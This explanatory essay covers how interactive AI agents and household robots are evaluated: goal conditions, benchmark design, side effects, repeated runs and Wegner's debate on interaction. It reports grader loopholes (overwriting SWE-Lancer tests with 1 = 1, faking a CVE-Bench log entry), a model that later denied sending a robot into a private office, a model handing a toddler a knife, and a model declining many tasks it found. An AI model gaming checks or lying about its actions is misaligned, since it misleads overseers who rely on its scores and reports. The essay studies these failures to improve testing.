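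The 8.1% figure is a rough guide at best. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect, and no task was messy enough to show what happens at the upper end of the scale. In one of their experiments, making a task messier raised the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to 50%, although people took 53 minutes instead of 24. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents, and the researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", failed to find it because the document used a slightly different name, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

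The measurements also stop at models from early 2025, such as o3. Current models are far more capable, so a point of messiness may not lower their performance by the same amount. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work. Since May 2026, it has also warned that the tasks can't reliably measure agents whose limit is above 16 hours of human work.

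### A world with its own timetable

Most of METR's environments stay as they are until the agent acts. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, instead has a simulated world that moves on by itself. Its 200 tasks are everyday projects such as planning a family trip, renovating a home or pursuing a rental dispute, and they cover a median of 29 simulated days. Each task has five parts:

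τ = (W₀, E, K, P, R)

W₀ is the initial state of the world. E is a timeline of events, and K is the set of services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar and flight booking. P describes the user and includes their preferences and what they allow the agent to do without asking. R is the list of weighted checks that determine the score. The world changes according to the formula

W_j = apply(W_(j−1), e_j, a_j)

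The new state depends on the previous state, the next event on the timeline (*e*_j) and whatever the agent does in response (*a*_j). About a fifth of the events are silent, meaning the agent gets no notice of them and no turn to respond, so *a*_j is empty. For example, when an airline delays a flight, the booking record changes, but the agent discovers the delay only if it checks the booking again.

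One task is to arrange a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. The mother's passport expires too soon for her to enter the country, the father needs a doctor's letter to carry his insulin on board, and a scammer asks for a visa fee by email. The agent must also stay within a strict budget throughout, which is a maintenance goal inside the larger achievement goal of arranging the trip. An agent can book every flight correctly and still overspend, so the designers check its work at each stage, over the trip as a whole and at the end.

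The seven models tested scored between 21.1 and 32.5 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. It passed 44.9% of the checks on single stages but 31.0% of those covering several stages. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can reason correctly and still fail because its picture of the world is out of date, for instance after a website changes or a database gets a new format.

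It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty in VibeLifeBench comes from silent changes. Models passed 18.5% to 32.0% of the checks on adapting to changes and recovering from problems. But they did about as badly on keeping records (18.9% to 28.0%), which an agent has to do even when nothing around it changes. Some checks also require a specific kind of written record that almost no model produced, so strict marking may explain part of the low score.

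The timetable makes the tests repeatable, since every model gets the same delays and the same fraudulent email. It also limits how far the world can respond. VibeLifeBench scripts the user's messages in advance, so the user doesn't react to what the agent has just done, even where a real person would. The benchmark is interactive because the agent's bookings and notes change what it finds later, but its events are fixed beforehand, like the questions in a static test.

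Results for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, suggest that noticing what needs doing may no longer be the main obstacle. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), always-on agents work in a simulated workplace and must find their own tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of them, more than any other model, but ranked only seventh overall because it declined to finish many of the tasks it found. In *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), where models direct robots while tasks change, it succeeded about as often with several robots (74.3%) as with one (73.5%), while a small model trained for these tasks fell from 67.6% with one robot to 11.4% with several. But GPT-6.1 Sol successfully resumed interrupted work only 57.1% of the time, so it still often lost track of goals it had put aside.

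*Memphis* (2026) reports a trial in which GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in a city for a week by exchanging messages and photographs with them. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to spend on parts, technicians and transport. Its goal was to deliver as many working, stable lamps as possible to a client by 17:00 on the last day. The workers finished two, the second at 15:45 that afternoon, and the model stopped work 22 minutes later.

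"As many as possible" isn't a goal state, because the agent could in principle always deliver more lamps. Thórisson and colleagues handle degrees of success by splitting them into separate tasks, such as one lamp, two lamps and three lamps, that the agent either completes or doesn't. This makes the trial easy to score, but the result is still hard to explain because it depends partly on the two workers. They made about 0.45 and 0.76 mistakes per hour, or roughly 23 in total over the week. These included misreading an instruction and changing their route without saying so. We can't tell from a single run how many lamps the same model would have delivered with more careful workers, or how many a human manager would have delivered with these two.

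## Writing down a goal and checking that it was reached

Before a tester can score a robot on cleaning a room, somebody has to define "clean". People can disagree about whether a room is clean, but a program that scores hundreds of runs has to apply one definition to all of them. The tester could write down four conditions: every sock is in the laundry basket, every cup is in the dishwasher, every book is on the shelf, and no stain covers the desk. Logicians call such statements *predicates*. Each is either true or false of the room at a given moment, and the room counts as clean when all four are true. Together they describe a partial state, which leaves the rest of the room unspecified, so many different arrangements qualify.

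*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard task for real and simulated robots, in which an agent must bring its environment into a goal state. The initial state is *s*₀, and *S*\* is the set of goal states, usually defined by a list of predicates. The agent receives a description of the goal, *g* = φ(*s*₀, *S*\*), and must reach any state in *S*\* using only what its sensors pick up. The tester knows *S*\* exactly, but the agent normally doesn't.

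The symbol φ stands for whatever the tester uses to convey the goal. It could be a set of coordinates, a photograph of the tidy room, a sentence or the predicates themselves. The tester could also let the robot look around the tidy room beforehand and later ask it to "make it like it was before". Most of these options leave part of the goal unspecified. For example, a photograph can't show whether the socks are inside a closed basket.

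Batra and colleagues advise against averaging how far each object ended up from its target, because one badly misplaced object would ruin the average for an otherwise tidy room. They prefer to set a tolerance for each object and score the percentage of objects that fall within it. The tolerance should suit the object, since a book can go anywhere on a table but a flower has to go into a narrow vase. Simple tests can work well. If only the saucer could hold a cup a few millimetres above the tabletop, measuring the cup's height is enough to establish that it is on the saucer. Everyday words are harder to turn into geometric tests. A cup can be "on" a table and a clock "on" a wall, but no single geometric rule covers both.

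### A goal in BEHAVIOR-1K

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, wrote down start and goal conditions for 1,000 everyday activities. They chose most of them by surveying 1,461 people about what they would want a robot to do. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor came out on top, and playing games came last. Annotators without special training then described each activity in a logic language called BDDL, which comes from a smaller predecessor, *BEHAVIOR* (2021). The goal for putting away decorations is a single line:

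Forall(decoration) { Inside(decoration, cabinet) }

In words, every decoration is inside the cabinet. The simulator stores every object's position, so it can check this at any moment. It also tracks properties such as temperature, and a chicken leg counts as cooked once it has reached 74°C.

Cut-off points of this kind can cause problems. In the predecessor, opening a window a crack could change its state from "not open" to "open" and complete the activity, although few people would call that window open. Li and colleagues therefore defined "open" and "closed" separately, so that a window can be neither.

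One of Li and colleagues' activities, cleaning a laundry room, is close to the untidy bedroom example. Its goal is that no dust covers the dryer, no mould covers the washing machine, and the washing machine is filled with vinegar. The annotator who wrote this goal left out the floor and required the vinegar to still be in the machine at the end. Experienced reviewers rated how reasonable the activity definitions were, and the average was 4.975 out of 5, so a definition can seem reasonable to a reader and still leave a lot out.

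### Results in simulated and real homes

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual competition that runs full-length tasks from this collection in simulated houses. Its *Evaluation and Rules* allows the robot's controller to use camera images, depth readings and data about the robot's own body, but not the simulator's record of where objects are. The organisers report how often a system completes the whole task, but they rank entries by the *Q-score*, which the *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of the goal's conditions that the system satisfied. A robot that puts away three of four decorations therefore gets partial credit.

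The 2025 competition had 50 tasks, which lasted 6.6 minutes on average according to the winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). That team's Q-score was 0.260. For 2026 the organisers doubled the number of tasks, added four houses and cut the time limit from twice to one and a half times what a person needs. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, with a Q-score of 0.615 and full success in 41.2% of runs on the private test. If every full success counts as 1, the failed runs must have satisfied about a third of their goals on average. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a Q-score of 0.6411 and full success in 45.40% of runs on the public test.

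Some of the rise since 2025 probably comes from the choice of tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the entry that finished ninth. Its Q-score was 0.446 on all 100 tasks but 0.371 on the 50 from the year before, so the new tasks were easier for it on average. But its score on the old tasks was still higher than the 0.260 the same team scored on them a year earlier.

General-purpose language models are also becoming useful for these tasks. The ninth-placed team used Astra for some tasks and π0.5, a model built specifically for controlling robots, for the rest. On 14 tasks, Astra scored 0.639 and π0.5 scored 0.108, but the team had picked those tasks because they were hard for π0.5. He and colleagues also mention a separate system built on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one run per task.

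Unlike a household robot, these robots never have to recognise that they have finished. *RoboHarness* (2026), which tests a language model on the 2025 tasks, explains that a run ends as soon as the goal is satisfied or time runs out.

Researchers have also moved from simulation into real rooms. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, robots attempted 12 tabletop tasks, including storing things and preparing food, in five household settings. The new system succeeded in 57.92% of trials, compared with 26.67% for π0.5. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot guided by GPT Astra tidy a kitchen it had never seen. It had to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away any cartons of milk or orange juice that had gone bad. A test in one kitchen isn't enough to tell how often the robot would succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a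 humanoid robot?* (2026) addresses that question in simulation. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes.

Checking is much harder in a real kitchen. A program can't look up where the cartons are, and it would also need to know which ones had gone bad. Batra and colleagues expected automatic scoring in the physical world to be very difficult for all but trivial tasks, because objects get hidden behind or inside other objects.

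### The same idea in software

An end state is easier to check on a computer because most of what matters is already recorded. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to read and change a database of bookings or orders. In one task, the agent succeeds if its only change to the database is to return a particular item from a particular order, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any information and phrase its replies in any way.

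Other benchmarks use similar checks. OSWorld checks the state of a desktop computer after the agent finishes. WebArena, where agents use websites, checks the site's state and the agent's written answer. AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine everyday apps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld's tests check for unintended changes as well as for the requested result.

All of these tests, like the household ones, depend on the premise that the system did the task if the final state satisfies the condition. This is often true, but the premise can fail in several ways.

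### Conditions that are too weak

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which talked to the customers and looked up their bookings, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

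Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing suitable baselines and using goal states complicated enough that an agent can't reach them by accident or by a trivial change. If readers know that doing nothing earns 38%, they will interpret a score of 35% very differently. But a more complicated goal state doesn't help when the right outcome is that nothing changes. In that case, the tester has to judge from the conversation whether the agent refused for the right reason, which is harder to automate than comparing two databases.

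BEHAVIOR-1K has a more worrying household example, the task of cleaning the bottom of an iron. The iron starts out tarnished and switched on, on an ironing board that also holds a newspaper. The only goal condition is that no tarnish covers the iron, so a robot could polish the iron, leave it on next to the newspaper and still meet the goal. Adding the condition "the iron is off" would fix this task, but someone has to notice the omission first. The annotators may have left the condition out because a person doing the job would switch the iron off without being told.

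Conditions can also be too strict, so that an agent completes the task but is still marked as failing. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed since the designers wrote the checks. This lowered the score of one leading agent of the time by 28 percentage points.

### Shortcuts

An agent can also satisfy the checker without doing the work. If a camera checks only that no clothes are visible on the bedroom floor, a robot can push them under the bed. The condition "every sock is inside the basket" is stricter, but if the checker counts only socks in the room, the robot can satisfy it by throwing them all out of the window, because the condition is automatically true when there are no socks to count.

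Zhu and colleagues found several such loopholes in software tests. One was in SWE-Lancer, which has agents add features to real programs and then runs tests on the result. The tests were in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent, but an agent could list the files in the archive and overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced each test with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, could score 100% without completing any task.

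Another benchmark, CVE-Bench, tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the length of the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

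The obvious remedy is to keep the agent away from the tests and the answers. Zhu and colleagues also suggest investigating odd results. In CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents succeeded at one type of attack every time, and traced this to a server that the agents could reach directly without attacking anything. But this method works only when a shortcut produces a suspicious pattern, and a loophole that helps in one task out of fifty may look like ordinary competence.

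Human review catches some of what automatic checks miss, but it is slow and reviewers miss things too. People had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by hand, but Zhu and colleagues cite later research in which agents could still pass 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect repairs. Many of the competing systems had nearly the same score, so these errors made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

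### Damage elsewhere

A robot can actually reach its goal and still leave its owner worse off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that might disturb things unrelated to the mess it is cleaning up, for example by knocking over a vase on the way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if a robot's objective covers only moving a box from one place to another, a route that breaks a vase is as good as one that doesn't, and the robot will take it if it is shorter.

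Batra and colleagues tried to prevent this with a "do no harm" test. The simplest version checks that no object outside the task has moved, and a robot that fails scores zero no matter how tidy the room is. Testers can refine this, for instance by ignoring objects whose movement doesn't matter or by measuring the force on fragile ones. AppWorld's tests for unintended changes apply the same idea to files and messages.

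A ban on changes penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones. In the ironing task, it would penalise a robot for switching off the iron. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put Claude models in control of a simulated robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. A test for unchanged objects would fail the robot for moving the knife, but it would also fail a robot that moved the knife out of the toddler's reach.

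Another approach compares the final state with the state the room would have been in if the robot had done nothing. This avoids blaming the robot for changes that would have happened anyway, such as coffee going cold. But if the hot iron would have scorched the newspaper without the robot, then by this measure a robot that polishes the iron and lets the paper burn has caused no side effect.

Listing the harms one by one doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that complex environments contain too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to write a penalty for each. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that some side effects are unavoidable. If the only way to move a box is to push it across the rug and dirty the rug, someone has to decide whether moving the box is worth it, because checking that other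 objects are unchanged can't settle that question.

### When the order of steps matters

Suppose the robot wipes the bathroom floor and then uses the same cloth on the kitchen table. Neither surface has visible dirt at the end, so the room passes the check, even though the table isn't clean enough to eat at. Similarly, a customer-service agent that cancels a booking and only then asks the customer for permission leaves the same database as one that asks first. Batra and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that places no conditions on the states between the start and the goal.

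A tester who cares about the order can write conditions on the whole path. *Linear temporal logic* adds a few operators to ordinary logic for this purpose. G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", and *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, which must eventually happen. For the cleaning robot, the tester could write:

G ¬broken(vase) ∧ (¬mopped(floor) U swept(floor)) ∧ F clean(room)

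Linear temporal logic can express goals such as "the vase is never broken", "the floor stays unmopped until the robot has swept it" and "at some point the room is clean". *EAI Report* describes a 2025 competition for language models that plan household activities, which used this logic instead of a single pass or fail for the whole task.

Checking a path condition requires a record of the path. Software usually provides one, because a program can log every command the agent gives. In a house, somebody has to watch or install cameras, because asking the robot is not reliable. In one scenario tested by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 sent the simulated robot into a private office. In 62 of 100 runs, the model later denied this despite knowing or suspecting that the robot had gone in. Once the robot has left the office, its final position does not show where it has been. For similar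 reasons, InteractiveBench notes that an end state can't prove that an agent remembered something.

Each path condition about the order of steps excludes some ways of doing the job, and some of those may be good. A tester who specifies every step is again comparing the agent with a single recorded solution, a problem that end states were meant to solve. It is probably sensible to write path conditions only where a different order would do harm.

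### Success by luck

A robot can drop a sock and have it land in the basket. The final state is correct, but the run is poor evidence that the robot could do it again. The remedy is to run the task several times, and then it matters a great deal how the tester counts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each of *k* independent attempts, its chances are:

- at least one success: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
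- success every time: *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts and one that succeeds in 80% are both almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, so a test that counts the best of five can't distinguish them. Their chances of succeeding all five times are 77% and 33%. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites APIFlow-Bench results that show the same pattern, in which scores for succeeding in all five runs spanned 44 percentage points, while scores for the best of five spanned only 7.

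The better measure depends on what the agent is for. Someone who wants a mathematical proof can discard four failed attempts and keep the fifth. An airline's agent gets only one attempt with each customer, so the airline cares whether it succeeds every time.

The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 household tasks, but not reliably. It had ten runs at each task and succeeded in 45.40% of them overall, so it averaged about five successes in ten on those 88 tasks. The starting scenes varied between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from harder scenes rather than chance.

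Repeated runs can take a lot of time and computation. The GPT-6 Astra system that attempted each BEHAVIOR task once used more than 70 million tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) and 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation. People take about six minutes per task. Outside a simulator, the tester also has to reset the room before every run.

Repeating a task only exposes failures that vary between runs. An agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks every time, so it would look perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for measuring consistency partly because comparing databases gives an unambiguous result. This is an advantage because the checker adds no variation of its own. But an unambiguous result can still be wrong, and repeated runs will then give the same wrong result each time.

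### Tasks with no goal state to write down

The remedies so far work only if a better condition exists and somebody can write it down, which is doubtful for some tasks. A program can check that a birthday poem has twelve lines and includes the right name, but no list of checks can identify the good poems. Testers usually ask people which of two poems they prefer, as GDPval does with professional work. This produces a usable score, but the goal is now to produce something the judge likes, and a system may learn to please judges in ways that have little to do with writing well.

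In other tasks, the goal emerges from a conversation. The owner of the untidy room may not know where the books should go until the robot asks, or until she sees them on the shelf and decides she wants them by the bed. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work. An AI system has to build a customer-service agent for a business whose requirements are partly in its records and partly known only to a simulated client. The models tested "communicate almost nothing to the client" and tend to deliver the first design that runs.

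The test scores the finished agent on its work with simulated customers it hasn't met before. It therefore still has a target, which the designers fixed before the conversation began. It can measure whether the agent finds out what a customer wants, but not whether it can help a customer who hasn't decided yet. No fixed target could measure that, because the right result depends on what the agent and customer work out together.

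Other jobs, like keeping a house in order for years, have no final state to inspect. A tester can turn such a job into a maintenance goal by choosing a period, such as a month, and checking the house every evening. But a robot might do very well that month while ignoring a slow leak behind the washing machine.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, uses the word "task" only for goals that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't qualify, since more effort always yields more paperclips. Even a goal that looks finite can lead to endless work, as in the entry's example of the Disney cartoon where Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop.

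In Arbital's example, the broomstick gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The goal is limited to one cauldron and one afternoon, and the score can't exceed 1. But the broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full enough, because its camera or memory may be faulty. If it is 99% sure, another bucket might make it 99.9% sure, and another 99.99%. An agent that tries to maximise its expected score will therefore keep pouring for as long as it can.

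The BEHAVIOR simulator ends the run automatically, but a robot in a real bedroom has to decide when it is sure enough to stop. It can look under the bed for socks a second or third time, and each look that finds none makes it slightly more likely that the room is clean.

Arbital's solution is to change the stopping rule so that the broomstick accepts any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, carries it out and then stops. This makes the goal a task in Arbital's sense, because extra effort no longer makes a plan any better. The rule still permits extra effort, such as flooding the workshop, which also gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. Arbital says that limits on effort and side effects would have to be added separately. A cleaning robot with the same rule could stop after looking under the bed once, but it could also empty every cupboard in the house to make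 sure.

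## Whether an interactive task can be reduced to a mapping

Any static test item can be described as an interactive task that lasts one step. The starting state is a question. The system's only observation is that question, and its only action is to submit an answer. The run then ends, and the system has reached the goal if its answer is accepted.

It is also possible to describe an interactive task as a mapping. An agent has to base each action on what it has seen and done so far. This is its *history*, which at step *t* consists of the observations *o* and actions *a* up to that point:

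h_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

A policy is a mapping from histories to actions, a_t = π(h_t). The slides for Drake University's *CS143*, an introductory AI course, define an agent's behaviour this way. If the agent makes random choices, the mapping gives a probability for each action. Language-model agents fit this description closely, since the model receives some or all of the history as text and returns the next action.

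Formally, then, each definition can express tasks of the other kind. But a static test also needs an answer key, and it is hard to write one for single steps of a longer task. Suppose a robot has to reach the kitchen and is halfway between two doors that lead there. A step towards either door is acceptable, so a key that judges each step separately has to accept both. A robot that keeps alternating between left and right would then get full marks without reaching the kitchen. The tester can make the key depend on how much time is left, but then has to know what every action would lead to.

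### Wegner's argument about driving home

The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (a 1996 draft, with a version published in 1997) that interactive tasks can't be reduced to algorithms. He compared an algorithm to a sales contract, which delivers an output in exchange for an input, and an interactive system to a marriage contract, which covers whatever happens while the marriage lasts.

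By an algorithm, Wegner means anything a Turing machine can do. Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and most computer scientists accept that it can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. This principle is called the Church-Turing thesis. Wegner points out that the machine finds its whole input on the tape at the start and accepts nothing from outside while it works. His argument about driving home from work then has three premises and a conclusion:

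1. An algorithm receives all its input before it starts.
2. Driving home requires input that arrives along the way, such as the sight of a cyclist pulling out.
3. That input depends on outside events that the driver doesn't control and can't know in advance.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can drive home from work.

Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, defend the third premise with the example of a self-driving car. If the car had to plan all its control signals before leaving, it would need a map of every pothole and grain of sand, because tiny things can affect its course. It would also need to know how the wind would blow and how every nearby pedestrian and driver would move. Goldin and Wegner say that only a fatalist could believe that anyone can compute people's actions ahead of time. A car with a video camera can instead react to what the camera records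 during the drive.

Wegner also gives an example from chess. A person who doesn't know the game plays two masters at once, White on one board and Black on the other, and copies each master's moves onto the other board. The masters are in effect playing each other, so the person wins one game and loses the other, or draws both. Wegner takes this to show that even a machine that only repeats its input can behave in richer ways than a Turing machine, because it makes use of the intelligence around it.

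### The premise that fails

Wegner is right that a driver has to watch the road and that nobody can write out the control signals before the car leaves. But the premise that an algorithm must get all its input at the start is false. A Turing machine that computes a single function does work that way, but a program that waits for more input is still an ordinary program.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, note that the computer in Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence is interactive in Wegner's sense, because it receives typed questions and prints replies. Turing saw no need for a new class of machine and used the digital computer he had already described.

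Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to turn a conventional Turing machine into an interactive one. They start with a machine that has one tape for input, one for output and one for working notes. They then change its rules so that, instead of halting, it returns to its starting state and keeps its notes. The result is still a Turing machine, although it never stops. After each reply it reads the next input, and its next reply can depend on everything that happened before.

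Ordinary algorithms also commonly rely on outside help. *Basic interactive algorithms* (Gurevich, 2025) uses the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version includes a step that takes a remainder without specifying how, so something outside the algorithm has to supply it. Gurevich treats a program that flips coins the same way, as a fixed procedure that requests the result of each flip from its environment.

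Another objection is that the model can include the environment. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students, notes that two interacting agents form a closed system if you model both of them. They form an interactive system only if you treat one as the environment, so whether the system is interactive depends on how you model it. Simulated benchmarks can be modelled as closed systems in this way. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot's controller and the house are both programs, and a computer can run them together from the starting scene to the final score without outside input.

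The objection is weaker for a real town, since nobody has a program that predicts its pedestrians. But the car needs a rule for responding to camera images as they arrive, not an exact prediction of the pedestrians. That rule can be an algorithm even when the images are unpredictable.

The chess example fails for a similar reason. Copying a move is about as simple as an algorithm can be, and the skill belongs to the two masters. The example is still a useful warning for testers, because someone who watched only one board would see master-level play and could easily credit it to the person copying the moves.

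Other critics also concluded that interaction adds no computing power. Prasse and Rittgen (1998) were among the first to reply, in *Why Church's thesis still holds*. Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, quotes their conclusion that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions no Turing machine can compute. *Practical intractability* (2012) distinguishes between describing a process better and computing more. An interactive model may well be a better description of a web server, but this doesn't let the server solve problems that a Turing machine can't.

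Wegner later tried to supply a formal proof, with Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*. The proof uses a possibly infinite chain of simple machines, each of which recognises one word and passes any other word to the next machine. An infinite chain can recognise any set of words, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. But somebody would have to know every word in the set to build the chain. Wegner and colleagues concede that the proof is "not effectively constructive but existential".

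### What a recording can replace

Cockshott and Michaelson describe an experiment with two identical computers running the same program. People type to the first computer throughout its working life, and a paper tape records every keystroke. The second computer then reads the tape, goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. They conclude that the difference between live and recorded input is "essentially trivial".

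Goldin and Wegner expect that replacing the car's camera with a prerecorded video of the road will usually lead to a wrong solution. This claim and the one about the paper tape are both correct, though they seem opposed, because the tape goes to a copy of the program that produced it, while the video may go to a driver who steers differently.

Suppose a weather program receives new measurements every morning for ten days and issues a forecast each time. As in Wegner's argument, its input arrives while the program runs and depends on outside events that nobody can fully predict. But the forecasts don't change the weather, so a tester can record the measurements once and use them to test any number of forecasting programs. A recording of a drive can't be reused like this, because a car's actions affect what its camera sees next.

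Cockshott and Michaelson grant Wegner one practical point about information. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or about half a million. If the computer never receives any input, everything it writes to the disk and sends out contains at most one bit more information than the chip did. It can rearrange that information forever without gaining any about the outside world. Connecting a keyboard or a network removes this limit. The same limit is why the cleaning robot has to look for the laundry basket, however powerful its processor is.

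### Eleven billion histories

Suppose an agent can make any of 10 observations at each step, and its task lasts 10 steps. There are 10 possible histories at the first step, 100 at the second and 10 billion at the last. If the agent always acts the same way after the same observations, its own actions add nothing to the count. The full mapping therefore has to cover

10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10¹⁰ = 11,111,111,110 histories

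The lecture notes *Agents and environment* (UFC, 2018) describe how to write out this table for a given agent by trying every possible sequence of observations and recording what the agent does. A static test with 1,000 of these sequences would cover about one in every 11 million. With 80 steps, the table would have roughly as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. A full table for chess would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, according to the Drake University slides.

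*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) discusses the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person might say at any point in an hour-long conversation. The machine could pass an hour-long interactive test by looking up every reply. A pure mapping from histories to replies is therefore logically possible, but the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a real system has to work out its replies in some more compact way.

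A static test can still be useful when the table is huge, because a small random sample can reveal a lot about the full set. Shieber calculates that a system that can handle no more than half of all inputs has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of getting over 75 right out of 100 chosen at random. With 1,000 inputs and the same 75% mark, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. These figures are the same whether the full set has a million inputs or 11 billion.

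But the tester has to sample from the right set. For a working agent, this means the histories that the agent itself will encounter, each as often as it encounters them. The probability of a particular history is a product:

P(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

The factors marked P are the probabilities of the environment's observations, and those marked π are the probabilities that the agent chooses each action. A test built from recordings uses the same environment, but its π factors are those of whoever was recorded. If a careful person cleaned the room and never dropped a cup, none of the recorded histories contains a broken one. A clumsy robot could score 100% on this test and still often break cups when it cleans the room itself, and the test would not measure how well it sweeps them up.

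The tester could write some histories with broken cups and add them to the test. This would show whether the robot reaches for the broom, but not how often it needs one. To find that out, the tester has to let the robot act. A ten-step run covers only ten histories, far fewer than the static test, but the robot's own actions led to them, so they include any unfamiliar situation that an early mistake creates.

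For evaluation, the main difference between the two kinds of test is whether the tested system helps determine its inputs. Computability can't settle which kind of test a task needs, because the forecaster and the driver can both be ordinary programs. A recording works well if the system's actions don't affect later inputs, or if the system acts very much like the person who made the recording.

### Interactive proofs

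Asking questions does seem to add a great deal of power in *interactive proofs*, a well-studied setting that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. Only the verifier is assumed to be honest.

Shieber explains the idea with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs have different structures, but the graphs are too large for the verifier to compare directly. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from.

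If the two graphs differ in structure, the prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be wrong half the time. The chance that a false claim passes *k* rounds is 1 in 2^*k*. After 20 rounds that is less than one in a million, so the verifier can be almost certain of the answer without comparing the two graphs.

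Complexity theorists have worked out exactly how much such conversations can prove. If the prover can only send a written proof for the verifier to check, the statements they can handle form a class called NP. If the two can talk, the class is called IP. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (More precisely, the memory may grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size.)

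One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written-out winning strategy must include a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, so it can grow as fast as the table of histories. By exchanging messages with the verifier, a prover can convince it that a winning strategy exists without writing the strategy out. They turn the claim into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier checks at randomly chosen numbers. Playing Hex wouldn't be enough, because winning a few games wouldn't show that the strategy beats every opponent.

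This works only if the prover can't predict the verifier's questions and the verifier accepts a tiny chance of error. If the prover could predict the questions, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single message. The verifier could then check that message like any written proof, so interaction would not extend what can be proved beyond NP. As with the paper tape, a recording can replace a conversation when one side's contributions are known in advance.

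The size of the gain also depends on PSPACE being larger than NP, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. And the result doesn't support Wegner's claim, because a Turing machine can solve every problem in PSPACE if it has enough time. The conversation lets the verifier check answers that would take far too long to compute.

### How "Interactive Benchmarks" defines interaction

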